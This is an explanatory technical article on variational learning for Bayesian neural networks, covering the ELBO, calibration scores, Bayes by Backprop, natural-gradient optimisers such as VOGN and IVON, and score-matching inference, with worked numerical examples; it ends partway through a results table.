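# Variational learning of neural-network weights: how good the uncertainty is, and what the approximation costs

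## What a distribution over weights is and how its quality is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction using many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data well. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over settings. It averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the data reasonably well, and how much those predictions differ gives a measure of uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so variational learning approximates it with a simpler one, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) in which each weight varies independently, and adjusts it with much the same gradient methods that train ordinary networks.

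Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2018), in *Variational Inference*, trace the variational approach to a neural-network procedure that Peterson and Anderson published in 1987 and to a similar one by Hinton and van Camp in 1993. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit the practical versions to Graves in 2011 and to Blundell and colleagues, whose 2015 method is called Bayes by Backprop. How much harm the approximation does is still disputed, partly because it can be judged in three ways: how far the simpler distribution is from the exact one, how good its predictions are, and whether a user can rely on the uncertainty it reports. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

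### Prior, likelihood and posterior in logistic regression

Logistic regression, a network with no hidden layers, is enough to illustrate the ideas in this section. The model multiplies the features x of an input by weights w and adds the products to get the logit, a = w·x. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns the logit into the probability of class 1, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98.

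The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a Gaussian centred on zero is the common choice. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D, a product with one factor per example. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

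The denominator p(D) is the evidence, the likelihood averaged over the prior: p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. A prediction for a new input x then averages the sigmoid over the posterior:

p(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ σ(w·x) p(w | D) dw

Yuan-Sen Ting's textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example of why a distribution over weights is useful. Suppose the two classes in the training data form well-separated clusters. Many straight lines separate them without error, and scaling up the weights for any such line moves every training probability closer to its correct label, so the likelihood has no maximum at finite weights. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights selects one line. The Bayesian prediction instead averages over all the plausible lines, and the prior keeps the weights finite. These lines agree near the training data but diverge far from it, so a new object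 far from the data gets a probability closer to 0.5.

The posterior here is not a Gaussian, because the logarithm of a sigmoid is not quadratic in the weights, but it has a single peak and usually approaches a Gaussian as the data grow. The prediction depends on the weights only through the logit. If the weights follow a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, the logit follows a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m·x and variance xᵀSx, so the prediction can be averaged by integrating over the logit alone instead of over hundreds of weights.

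### One prediction, averaged

Take an input whose logit has mean 4 and standard deviation 3. A user who plugs in the mean gets σ(4) = 0.98. To average over the spread one needs the mean of σ(a) when a is Gaussian, which has no closed form, but in 1992 MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation and called its effect "moderation". The standard derivation replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative curve of a Gaussian, scaled to have the same slope at zero. The average of that curve over a Gaussian does have a closed form, and converting back to a sigmoid gives, for logit mean μ and standard deviation s,

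average confidence ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

With μ = 4 and s = 3, the square root is 2.13, so the logit falls to 1.88 and the confidence to 0.87. Direct numerical integration gives 0.874, so the shortcut is off by less than one percentage point.

If the answer turns out to be wrong, the plug-in prediction gave the true class a probability of 0.018 and the averaged one gave it 0.13. The log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, about 4.0 for the plug-in prediction and 2.0 for the averaged one. If the answer is right, averaging raises the log-loss slightly, from 0.02 to 0.14. Averaging therefore lowers the mean log-loss on inputs like this one when more than about 6% of the answers are wrong. It does not change accuracy. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, averaging pulls a two-class probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the predicted class stays the same.

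Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, tested the effect on real patient data. They used GUSTO-I, a heart-attack trial with 40,830 patients, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. They drew samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients, 500 times each, fitted logistic regressions and scored them on the patients left out. Their main score was net benefit, which weighs useful treatments against needless ones when doctors treat everyone above a chosen risk. At a 2% risk threshold and with no shrinkage in the prior, averaged predictions from 250 patients had the same net benefit as plug-in predictions from about 520. With a prior that shrinks the coefficients (Bayesian ridge), the equivalent figure was 295, and for samples of 1,000 patients it was 1,078. Averaging therefore helped most when data were few and the prior was weak. Without shrinkage, however, the averaged probabilities had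 a larger squared error than the plug-in ones in the small samples. MacKay's formula performed almost identically to accurate numerical integration.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach for a network

For a network with hidden layers, f(x; w) replaces w·x and Bayes' rule keeps its form. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) write the prediction as the same integral. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing a weight setting from the posterior and running the network, then averaging the output probabilities.

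Getting the draws is the hard part. The network's output is no longer linear in the weights, so a Gaussian over the weights does not give a Gaussian logit, and the prediction no longer reduces to a one-dimensional integral. The evidence is an integral over as many dimensions as there are weights. A grid with 100 points per weight needs 10²⁰ evaluations for ten weights, and networks have millions of weights.

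The posterior also has an enormous number of peaks. A neuron adds up its inputs, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum, as *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) explains. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The usual priors also give both settings the same density, so the posterior has the same height at each. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, puts the number of identically shaped peaks as factorial in the number of neurons. For a network with just two hidden neurons, a plot of 10,000 trained checkpoints in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows the main peak twice. These duplicates do not harm predictions, but they make sampling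 harder. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) reports that samplers reject most of their proposals, get stuck around one peak, and waste computing time on copies. Other peaks correspond to different functions, and missing those does change the predictions.

As of 2026, samples that predict well are available for mid-sized networks, though the exact posterior is still out of reach. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling from a network's posterior takes roughly as long as the training run that found that point. They collect results on image classifiers with up to 73 million weights and on the fine-tuning of the language model Llama 3, where sampling covered 218 million of its 8 billion weights. On an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached an average log-probability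 of −0.26 per test image, against −0.30 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The paper is advocacy, and good test scores do not prove that the chains have visited all of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer name sufficient exploration as one of two core open problems.

### The bound that variational learning minimises

Variational learning starts from a family of manageable distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write E_q for an average over weights drawn from q. Then

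KL(q ‖ p) = E_q log q(w) − E_q log p(w)

The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is also asymmetric. With q as its first argument, it penalizes q severely for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for leaving out weights that the posterior allows. Variational methods therefore generally underestimate the variance of the posterior, as Blei and colleagues note.

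The divergence from q to the posterior contains the unknown evidence, so nobody can minimise it directly. The way round is short. Take Bayes' rule in logarithms, log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and insert it:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q log q(w) − E_q log p(w) − E_q log p(D | w) + log p(D)

The evidence does not depend on w, so it comes out of the average unchanged. The terms with log q(w) and log p(w) together make up the KL divergence from q to the prior. Rearranging gives

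log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior), where ELBO(q) = E_q log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) can never exceed the log evidence, because the KL divergence between q and the posterior cannot be negative. It depends only on the likelihood, the prior and q, which are all known. Training takes gradient steps on the parameters of q to minimise the negative ELBO, which is the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence of q from the prior.

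For a fixed model, prior and data set, log p(D) is a constant, so it cancels when we subtract one approximation's negative ELBO from another's. If the two values are 210 and 203 nats, the second approximation is exactly 7 nats closer to the posterior in KL divergence. We can make this comparison without knowing the posterior, but it doesn't tell us how far either approximation is from it, and the KL divergence of the second could be 1 nat or 100.

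The negative ELBO can't show which approximation is closer to its posterior when the prior, architecture or training data differ, because the log evidence changes too. Suppose that under one prior the negative log evidence is 200 and q is 3 nats from the posterior, giving a negative ELBO of 203. Under another prior, the negative log evidence is 188 and q is 10 nats from the posterior, giving 198. The second negative ELBO is lower although the approximation is worse. People do use the ELBO to choose between models, assuming it is close to the log evidence. Blei and colleagues accept that this sometimes works but call it "not justified in theory".

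Even within one model, KL divergence over weights is an imperfect guide to how closely q's predictions match the posterior's. By Pinsker's inequality, the averaged probability of any class differs between the two by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a difference of at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the difference. Even a large divergence can be harmless, as the duplicate peaks show. If the posterior consists of K identical peaks that do not overlap, and q matches one of them perfectly, then q is K times as dense as the posterior inside that peak. The divergence is therefore ln K, yet the predictions are identical to the posterior's. For a layer of 100 interchangeable neurons, K is 100 factorial and the divergence is about 364 nats. This amount cancels between two approximations that each cover a single peak, which is another reason to trust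 differences in the ELBO more than its absolute value.

### Scoring the predictions

Most studies of networks therefore judge an approximation by its predictions on test data. Four scores recur.

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the correct class gets the highest probability. Log-loss, which many papers call negative log-likelihood or NLL, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. With two classes and probability p for the correct one, it is the average of (1 − p)²; some authors sum over both classes, which doubles the score. Lower is better for both log-loss and the Brier score. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the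 true probabilities.

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks only whether confidence matches accuracy. The analyst sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of examples:

ECE = Σ (share of examples in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

These scores can rank two models differently. In an invented example with a two-class test set, classifier A gives its chosen class a probability of 0.999 every time and is right on 95% of the examples. Classifier B always gives 0.90 and is right on 90%.

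| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | A |
| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.090 | A |
| Log-loss | 0.346 | 0.325 | B |
| ECE | 0.049 | 0.000 | B |

Log-loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, but they rank the models in opposite orders. Nearly all of A's log-loss comes from its few errors, each with a loss of 6.9 nats. The Brier score caps the penalty for any one error at 1, so A scores better on it because it is more accurate.

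A's overconfidence is also easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. A constant of about 2.3 lowers A's confidence to 0.95, its log-loss to 0.20 and its ECE to zero, and A then beats or ties with B on every row. A comparison that omits this step may credit a Bayesian method with an improvement that temperature scaling alone could have produced. Ashukha and colleagues, cited in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, found that common scores overstate the gains from ensembles unless the comparison controls for calibration in this way.

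ECE is the least trustworthy of the four measures. A model that predicts 0.5 for every input has an ECE of zero on a test set with two equally common classes, even though it can't tell them apart. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If half the predictions have confidence 0.7, half have 0.9, and both halves are right 80% of the time, the ECE is 0.10 when the halves are in separate bins and zero when they share one.

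### Limited data and noisy labels

A probability near 0.5 can come from noise in the labels, called aleatoric uncertainty, or from limited data, called epistemic uncertainty. A smudged digit that may be a 3 or an 8 is an example of the first. A clear digit in a handwriting style that the training set lacks is an example of the second, because different plausible weight settings classify it differently. Jospin and colleagues represent aleatoric uncertainty with the likelihood p(y | x, w) and epistemic uncertainty with the posterior over weights. More training examples narrow the posterior but do not reduce the noise.

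The averaged prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose every plausible weight setting gives a probability of 0.5 for the smudged digit, while for the unfamiliar handwriting half the settings give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Both averages are 0.5. The cases can be separated by comparing two entropies, where entropy is −Σ p log p and is largest when the classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.69 nats for both digits, but the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.69 for the smudged digit and 0.06 for the unfamiliar handwriting. The difference between these two quantities is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is zero for the smudged digit and 0.64 for the handwriting. Researchers take it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and also use it as a score for unfamiliar inputs.

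If the variational approximation q is too narrow and covers only weight settings that make similar predictions, the difference shrinks towards zero and the handwriting looks like an easy case. The split depends on the model, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention. A model given a measurement it previously lacked can learn some of what had counted as noise in the labels.

### The methods that serve as comparisons

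Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual reference for the exact posterior, which its samples approach if it runs long enough. The algorithm treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, gives the current weights a random push, simulates their motion for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. The acceptance test needs only a ratio of posterior densities, so the unknown evidence cancels, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. HMC returns samples, not a formula for a density, so it is usually compared with other methods on their predictions.

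After ordinary training, the Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the network's final weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. Many users apply it only to the last layer. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also uses a Gaussian, but fits it to the weights the optimiser passes through late in training.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, also switches off random units at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes. This amounts to variational learning with an unusual q.

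A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, that are trained separately from different random initial weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, though each member requires its own training run. Sommer and Rügamer point out that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Five isolated points have no density over the weights, and their KL divergence from the posterior is infinite, so an ensemble can be compared with a variational method on its predictions but not on the ELBO.

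## How the distribution is trained

When every weight has its own independent Gaussian, training adjusts a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each weight (σ no longer stands for the sigmoid). The expected data loss in the negative ELBO has no closed form once a network has hidden layers. Practical methods estimate it from random draws of the weights, often one per training step, and much of the work on these methods has dealt with the noise in those estimates.

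### From description length to Bayes by Backprop

Hinton and van Camp came to this objective in 1993 through data compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit the weights of a network, followed by corrections for the network's errors. Very precise weights keep the corrections short but take many bits themselves, so it pays to send each weight only as precisely as the task requires. The KL divergence from q to the prior is the price of the weights, the expected data loss is the price of the corrections, and the total is the negative ELBO. For a weight whose prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision k (one over the variance), the price in nats is

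KL = ½ [ k(m² + σ²) − 1 − ln(kσ²) ]

With k = 1 and m = 1, the penalty for a weight is 2.3 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 4.6 nats if it is 0.01. A weight that has no effect on the loss has no penalty if its distribution equals the prior.

Graves brought the idea to larger networks in 2011, using gradient descent. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, then made the gradients unbiased and allowed priors other than the Gaussian. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, rests on rewriting a random weight as

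w = m + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian

This is the reparameterisation trick. The randomness now sits in ε, which doesn't depend on m or σ, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the loss with respect to both. Let G be the gradient of the total data loss at the sampled weight. With learning rate α and a Gaussian prior, one step is

m ← m − α (G + km)

σ ← σ − α (Gε + kσ − 1/σ)

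The term with G in each bracket comes from the data, and the rest comes from the KL divergence. Both updates use the same G, so one backward pass is enough to update the mean and the standard deviation.

Blundell and colleagues' version differs in two details. They train a parameter ρ with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which keeps σ positive, and they estimate the KL divergence from the sampled weights, which allows priors for which it has no exact formula. Where an exact formula existed, it and the sampled estimate worked equally well. Their best prior was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5 as the default in one implementation. Learning these widths during training made the results worse, because the prior has so few parameters that it quickly adapts to the poor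 initial weights and then keeps later weights close to them.

The KL divergence applies to the whole data set, so training on minibatches requires dividing it among them. Graves gave each of the M minibatches in a pass an equal share. Blundell and colleagues preferred to give minibatch i a share of 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1), so the first gets about half of the KL divergence, the next about a quarter, and the late ones almost none.

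### Noise and doubled parameters

σ settles where the terms in its update cancel on average. The average of Gε equals σ times the average curvature (second derivative) of the data loss, so the terms cancel when 1/σ² = k + average curvature. A weight gets a narrow distribution if small changes to it raise the loss steeply.

A single draw gives a noisy estimate of the curvature. Suppose the total loss is a parabola around m, with slope 41 at m and curvature 90, and σ is 0.1. Then G = 41 + 9ε and Gε = 41ε + 9ε². The useful signal is the average of Gε, which is 9, but the standard deviation is 43. The slope at m causes nearly all of this noise and contributes nothing to the average. The problem usually persists late in training, because the slope on a minibatch is usually not close to zero even when the slope over the full data set is.

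A larger minibatch reduces the variance of the gradient less than one would expect, because all its examples normally share one draw of the weights. If V is the variance of one example's gradient and C is the covariance between the gradients of two examples with the same draw, the average over M examples has variance V/M + (1 − 1/M)C. As M grows, this variance approaches C rather than zero.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling proposed a remedy in 2015, the local reparameterisation trick. A unit in a fully connected layer multiplies each input aᵢ by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means mᵢ and variances σᵢ², the sum is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢmᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². One can therefore draw the sum directly for each example, instead of the weights. This makes C zero for that layer, but it requires that the weights are independent and that each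 is used only once per example, and convolutional layers reuse their weights. Flipout, which Wen and colleagues published in 2018, works for more kinds of layer. It draws one set of perturbations per minibatch and flips their signs in a different random pattern for each example. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so every example still gets a valid draw, and the draws for different examples are uncorrelated.

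Neither remedy reduces the number of parameters. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, stores three numbers for each parameter: its value, a running average of its gradient and a running average of its squared gradient. Bayes by Backprop has two parameters per weight, so training it with Adam requires six numbers per weight, compared with three in ordinary training. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018) noted this extra memory use in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* and measured how slowly the method converges. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on 690 examples for 5,000 steps, with minibatches of 1 to 128 examples. Plain gradient training was slower and noisier than a natural-gradient method. The gap narrowed when they drew 16 weight samples per step instead of one, but each extra sample needs its own forward and backward pass.

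### The natural-gradient update

An ordinary gradient step treats a change of 0.1 in a mean as equally large for every weight, but how much that changes the distribution depends on the weight's standard deviation, σ. If σ is 1, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats between the new Gaussian and the old one. If σ is 0.01, the same move gives 50 nats. A natural-gradient step measures its length by this divergence.

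For a Gaussian the step has a simple form. Write ℓ(w) for the average loss per training example, so that the total over N examples is Nℓ(w), and L for the negative ELBO. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian changes the average of a function at the rate of its average slope, and raising the variance changes it at half the rate of its average curvature. Therefore

∂L/∂m = N E_q[ℓ′] + km

∂L/∂σ² = ½ ( N E_q[ℓ″] + k − 1/σ² )

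Khan and colleagues take the step in what statisticians call the natural parameters of the Gaussian, m/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The natural gradient for these two equals the ordinary gradient with respect to the averages of w and w², which are m and m² + σ², so nobody has to invert a large matrix. For −1/(2σ²), a step of size ρ gives

1/σ²_new = 1/σ² + 2ρ ∂L/∂σ² = (1 − ρ)/σ² + ρ ( N E_q[ℓ″] + k )

The precision is thus a running average of the curvature plus the precision of the prior. For m/σ², the chain rule turns the gradient into ∂L/∂m − 2m ∂L/∂σ², and the step is

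m_new/σ²_new = m/σ² − ρ ( ∂L/∂m − 2m ∂L/∂σ² ) = m/σ²_new − ρ ∂L/∂m

Multiplying by σ²_new leaves

m_new = m − ρ σ²_new ( N E_q[ℓ′] + km )

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature. Here the variance scales the slope instead, so weights that the data determine precisely take shorter steps than uncertain ones.

To get a form that looks like a deep-learning optimiser, divide by N. Let δ = k/N and define h by 1/σ² = N(h + δ). Then

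h ← (1 − ρ)h + ρ E_q[ℓ″]

m ← m − ρ ( E_q[ℓ′] + δm ) / (h + δ)

Khan and colleagues call this variational online Newton, or VON. The prior has become weight decay of strength δ, which pulls weights towards zero. The number h sets both the step size and the uncertainty, so σ needs no separate memory. The same derivation gives a full covariance when matrices replace h and σ². *SLANG* (Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) makes this practical by keeping only a few directions of correlation.

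### Getting the curvature cheaply

VON needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a network. They can also be negative, because the loss is not convex. If h + δ falls below zero, the Gaussian has a negative variance.

Variational online Gauss–Newton (VOGN), also by Khan and colleagues, replaces the second derivative with an average of squared gradients, one per example:

ĥ = (1/M) Σ gᵢ²

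This approximation to the curvature can't be negative. It improves as the network fits the data better, though Khan and colleagues don't expect its error to vanish when the weights are drawn from q. Graves had already used the same approximation in 2011.

Adam also squares gradients, but only after averaging them over the minibatch. If two examples have gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, the average of their squares is 0.09, but the square of their average is zero. Khan and colleagues proved that the square of the minibatch average has the expected value wH + (1 − w)g², where H is the average squared gradient over the whole data set, g is the full gradient and w = (N − M)/(M(N − 1)). With N = 50,000 examples and minibatches of M = 128, w is about 1/128. Near a minimum, where g is small, this estimate of H is therefore about 128 times too low, and σ can be 11 times too wide. Their method, Vadam, uses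 this estimate despite the error because it makes the code simpler.

VOGN's better estimate takes longer to compute because it needs the gradient for each example, and standard software returns only the sum over a minibatch. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Each pass through the data took 76 seconds with VOGN and 44 with Adam.

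Improved variational online Newton (IVON), from Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, avoids the per-example gradients. It multiplies the minibatch gradient ĝ by the weight's perturbation and divides by the variance:

ĥ = ĝ (w − m)/σ²

Apart from scaling, this estimate is the product Gε from Bayes by Backprop, divided by σ. Its average over q is exactly the average curvature, but it has the same noise as Gε. Khan and colleagues considered it in 2018 and warned that its variance is high and that it can make h negative. A slow running average and a correction from *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* (Lin, Schmidt and Khan, 2020) make it usable.

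Shen and colleagues tried all three estimates on the same small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes. The squared average reached 88.8% accuracy with a log-loss of 0.464. Per-example squares, which VOGN uses, reached 92.4% and 0.226 but took 645 MB of memory instead of 363 MB. IVON's estimate reached 92.6% and 0.219 with 363 MB. IVON's small lead over VOGN is within the variation between runs, so the reason to prefer IVON is that it uses less memory.

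### IVON line by line

The table shows one step of IVON beside one step of Adam. β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1, t is the step number, and λ is normally N, the number of training examples.

| Line | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Choose weights | use the current w | draw w = m + σε |
| Gradient | ĝ at w | ĝ at w |
| Scale signal | ĝ² | ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ² |
| Momentum | g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ | the same |
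| Running scale | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ² | h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) |
| Start-up correction | divide g by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ | divide g by 1 − β₁ᵗ only |
| Update | w ← w − αg/(√v + tiny constant) | m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ) |
| Uncertainty | none | σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

Adam divides by √v, which doubles if all gradients double, so the size of its steps hardly depends on the size of the gradients. IVON divides by curvature without taking a square root, as Newton's method does, so its steps can be very long when h + δ is very small. For transformers, the networks behind language models, Shen and colleagues limit the size of (g + δm)/(h + δ) to 0.001 for each weight.

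The last term in the line for h is the correction that keeps variances positive. To see why it works, write s = h + δ, r = 1 − β₂ and D = h − ĥ. Without the correction the new value of s is s − rD, which is negative if D is large enough. With it, the new value is

s − rD + r²D²/(2s) = [ s² + (s − rD)² ] / (2s)

The right-hand side is at least s/2, so whatever the curvature estimate, one step can at most halve the precision and double the variance. The sum h + δ stays positive, though h alone may fall slightly below zero. Lin and colleagues proved this positivity for full precision matrices as well.

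### One step for one weight

Take N = 1,000, a mean of 1, h = 0.09 and weight decay δ = 0.01. The standard deviation is 1/√(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.1. Suppose this is the first step, the sampled weight is 1.1 and the minibatch gradient there is 0.05. The curvature estimate is

ĥ = 0.05 × (1.1 − 1)/0.1² = 0.5

This is more than five times the current h, but a single estimate means little. If the true curvature is 0.09, the slope at the mean is 0.05 − 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.041. Had the draw been 0.9 instead of 1.1, the gradient would have been 0.032 and the estimate −0.32. The two estimates average to exactly 0.09. (This is the parabola from before, divided by N.)

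With β₂ = 0.99999, the new h is 0.09 + 0.00001 × 0.41 = 0.0900041. The positivity correction adds less than a billionth. The slow average reduces the noise. A single estimate in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.43, while the running average of many independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.001. With β₂ = 0.999, a usual value for Adam, the average's standard deviation would be 0.01, or a tenth of h.

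On the first step, the start-up correction makes the averaged gradient 0.05. Adding weight decay gives 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.06, and dividing by h + δ gives 0.6. Shen and colleagues suggest multiplying the learning rate by the initial h + δ, so a nominal rate of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The mean moves by 0.006, to 0.994, the same step plain gradient descent would take with a rate of 0.1. Without weight decay, Adam's first step would be 0.1 for any gradient that isn't tiny. The standard deviation of q barely changes, to 0.099998.

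The correction matters when β₂ is lower or h + δ is near zero. With β₂ = 0.8 and a gradient of −0.05 at the same draw, ĥ is −0.5 and the correction raises h + δ from −0.018 to 0.052.

### Settings and limits

Most of IVON's settings carry over from ordinary training. Shen and colleagues use β₁ = 0.9. For convolutional image networks, they use the learning rate and weight decay that suit plain gradient descent, and for transformers they use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.3. They advise a β₂ of about 0.99999, because training sometimes became unstable at 0.999 or 0.9999. Setting λ to a value other than N tempers the posterior, which they do mainly when fine-tuning on very small data sets. The right value of N is less clear when training uses randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Osawa and colleagues got better results with VOGN by counting each CIFAR-10 image ten times, which by itself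 makes σ about three times smaller.

The initial value of h, h₀, needs the most care because it sets how much noise the weights start with. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, h₀ = 0.001 gave every weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.13, and the network stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. At h₀ = 0.5, the initial standard deviation was 0.006, and accuracy peaked at 92.7% with an ECE of 0.007. Raising h₀ to 5 lowered accuracy only slightly, to 92.3%, but increased the ECE to 0.033. The best value depends on the network. An h₀ of 0.001 worked for language models with the GPT-2 architecture, which were trained with clipped steps.

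Because the average is slow, h₀ also affects h for a long time. Those language models trained for 100,000 steps with β₂ = 0.99999, so h₀ still had a weight of 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37 in h when training ended. For weights whose true curvature is far below h₀, the final σ depends more on the choice of h₀ than on the data. This can happen even when test scores are good, so individual variances are safer to interpret after checking how far h has moved from h₀.

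One weight sample per training step is usually enough. Prediction requires more. Shen and colleagues average 64 networks in most tests, and on GPT-2 the average outperformed the single network with the mean weights only when it included more than eight samples. Each sample requires a full pass through the network. When training runs on several processors, each can draw its own weights, which reduces the noise without adding computation.

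Shen and colleagues say IVON needs nearly the same computation as Adam. On their small image classifier, both took 0.38 hours, while VOGN took 0.68. But on GPT-2 models with 125 and 355 million weights, IVON took 23% and 19% longer than AdamW, the variant of Adam with separate weight decay, and used up to 17% more memory. Shen and colleagues suspect that the sampling step and unoptimised code cause the overhead.

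Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the minibatch, is a harder limit. Shen and colleagues report that IVON does not work well with it, and their ImageNet network uses a different kind of normalisation. Osawa and colleagues, however, found that batch normalisation worked with VOGN straight away, as long as the normalisation layers' own parameters had no uncertainty. The two optimisers differ mainly in how they estimate curvature, and Shen and colleagues do not settle why IVON has trouble. The stored means and variances may be the cause, since they mix many different weight draws and might fit none of them well, but this would affect VOGN too.

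### Matching scores instead of minimising the ELBO

All these methods minimise the negative ELBO, whose KL divergence allows q to miss whole peaks of the posterior. To avoid this, *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) proposes a loss that uses the score, which here means the gradient of a distribution's log density with respect to the weights. The posterior's score doesn't depend on the unknown evidence, so backpropagation can compute it. Two smooth distributions with the same score everywhere are identical.

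From the current approximation q_t, Kim's method looks for the next q by minimising

E_{w from q_t} [ ‖∇log q(w) − ∇log p(w | D)‖² + α_t ‖∇log q(w) − ∇log q_t(w)‖² ]

The first term pulls the score of q towards that of the posterior, and the second keeps it near the previous approximation. The factor α_t rises from 0 to 1 during training. In practice, each iteration draws one weight setting, computes its gradient on a minibatch, and takes two small steps on the parameters of q while keeping the draw fixed. Older score-matching methods needed the exact gradient over all the data or had to differentiate twice through the network. In a test on an artificial posterior with five peaks, with a mixture of Gaussians as q, the final KL divergence from the target to q was 0.015 nats, compared with 0.45 nats without the second term. Kim's proof of convergence assumes that every minimisation is exact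 and that q is flexible enough to follow the posterior's score, though Kim acknowledges that the second assumption may fail in practice.

On the large networks q is again a Gaussian with independent weights, and for that family the change of loss is smaller than it looks. The score of a Gaussian is a straight line in each weight, −(w − m)/σ². Fitting it to the posterior's score is a linear regression, and the best slope is minus the average curvature. The exact minimum of Kim's loss therefore has precision

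1/σ²_new = ( α_t/σ² + N E_q[ℓ″] + k ) / (1 + α_t)

This is the natural-gradient update from above with ρ = 1/(1 + α_t), and the updates to the mean also match. Exact steps would stop at the same points as ELBO training, and a single Gaussian still covers only one peak. Consistent with this, Kim's small-scale tests on four posteriors from ordinary statistical models, with a Gaussian q, found that score matching and ELBO training reached the same negative ELBO, but score matching got there much faster. Any gain on networks with this q probably comes from better optimisation, not a better target.

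Kim tested the method on two pretrained image networks, ResNet-101 with 43 million weights and the vision transformer ViT-L-32 with 305 million, using the pretrained weights as the prior mean. The main comparison was with ADVI, which trains q on the ELBO with the reparameterisation trick, much as Bayes by Backprop does. The table gives test log-loss on four image collections and the p-value for the difference between score matching and ADVI.

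| Network and data | ADVI | Score matching | Monte Carlo dropout | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, Pets | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.316 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-101, Flowers | 0.510 | 0.468 | 0.550 | 0.24 |
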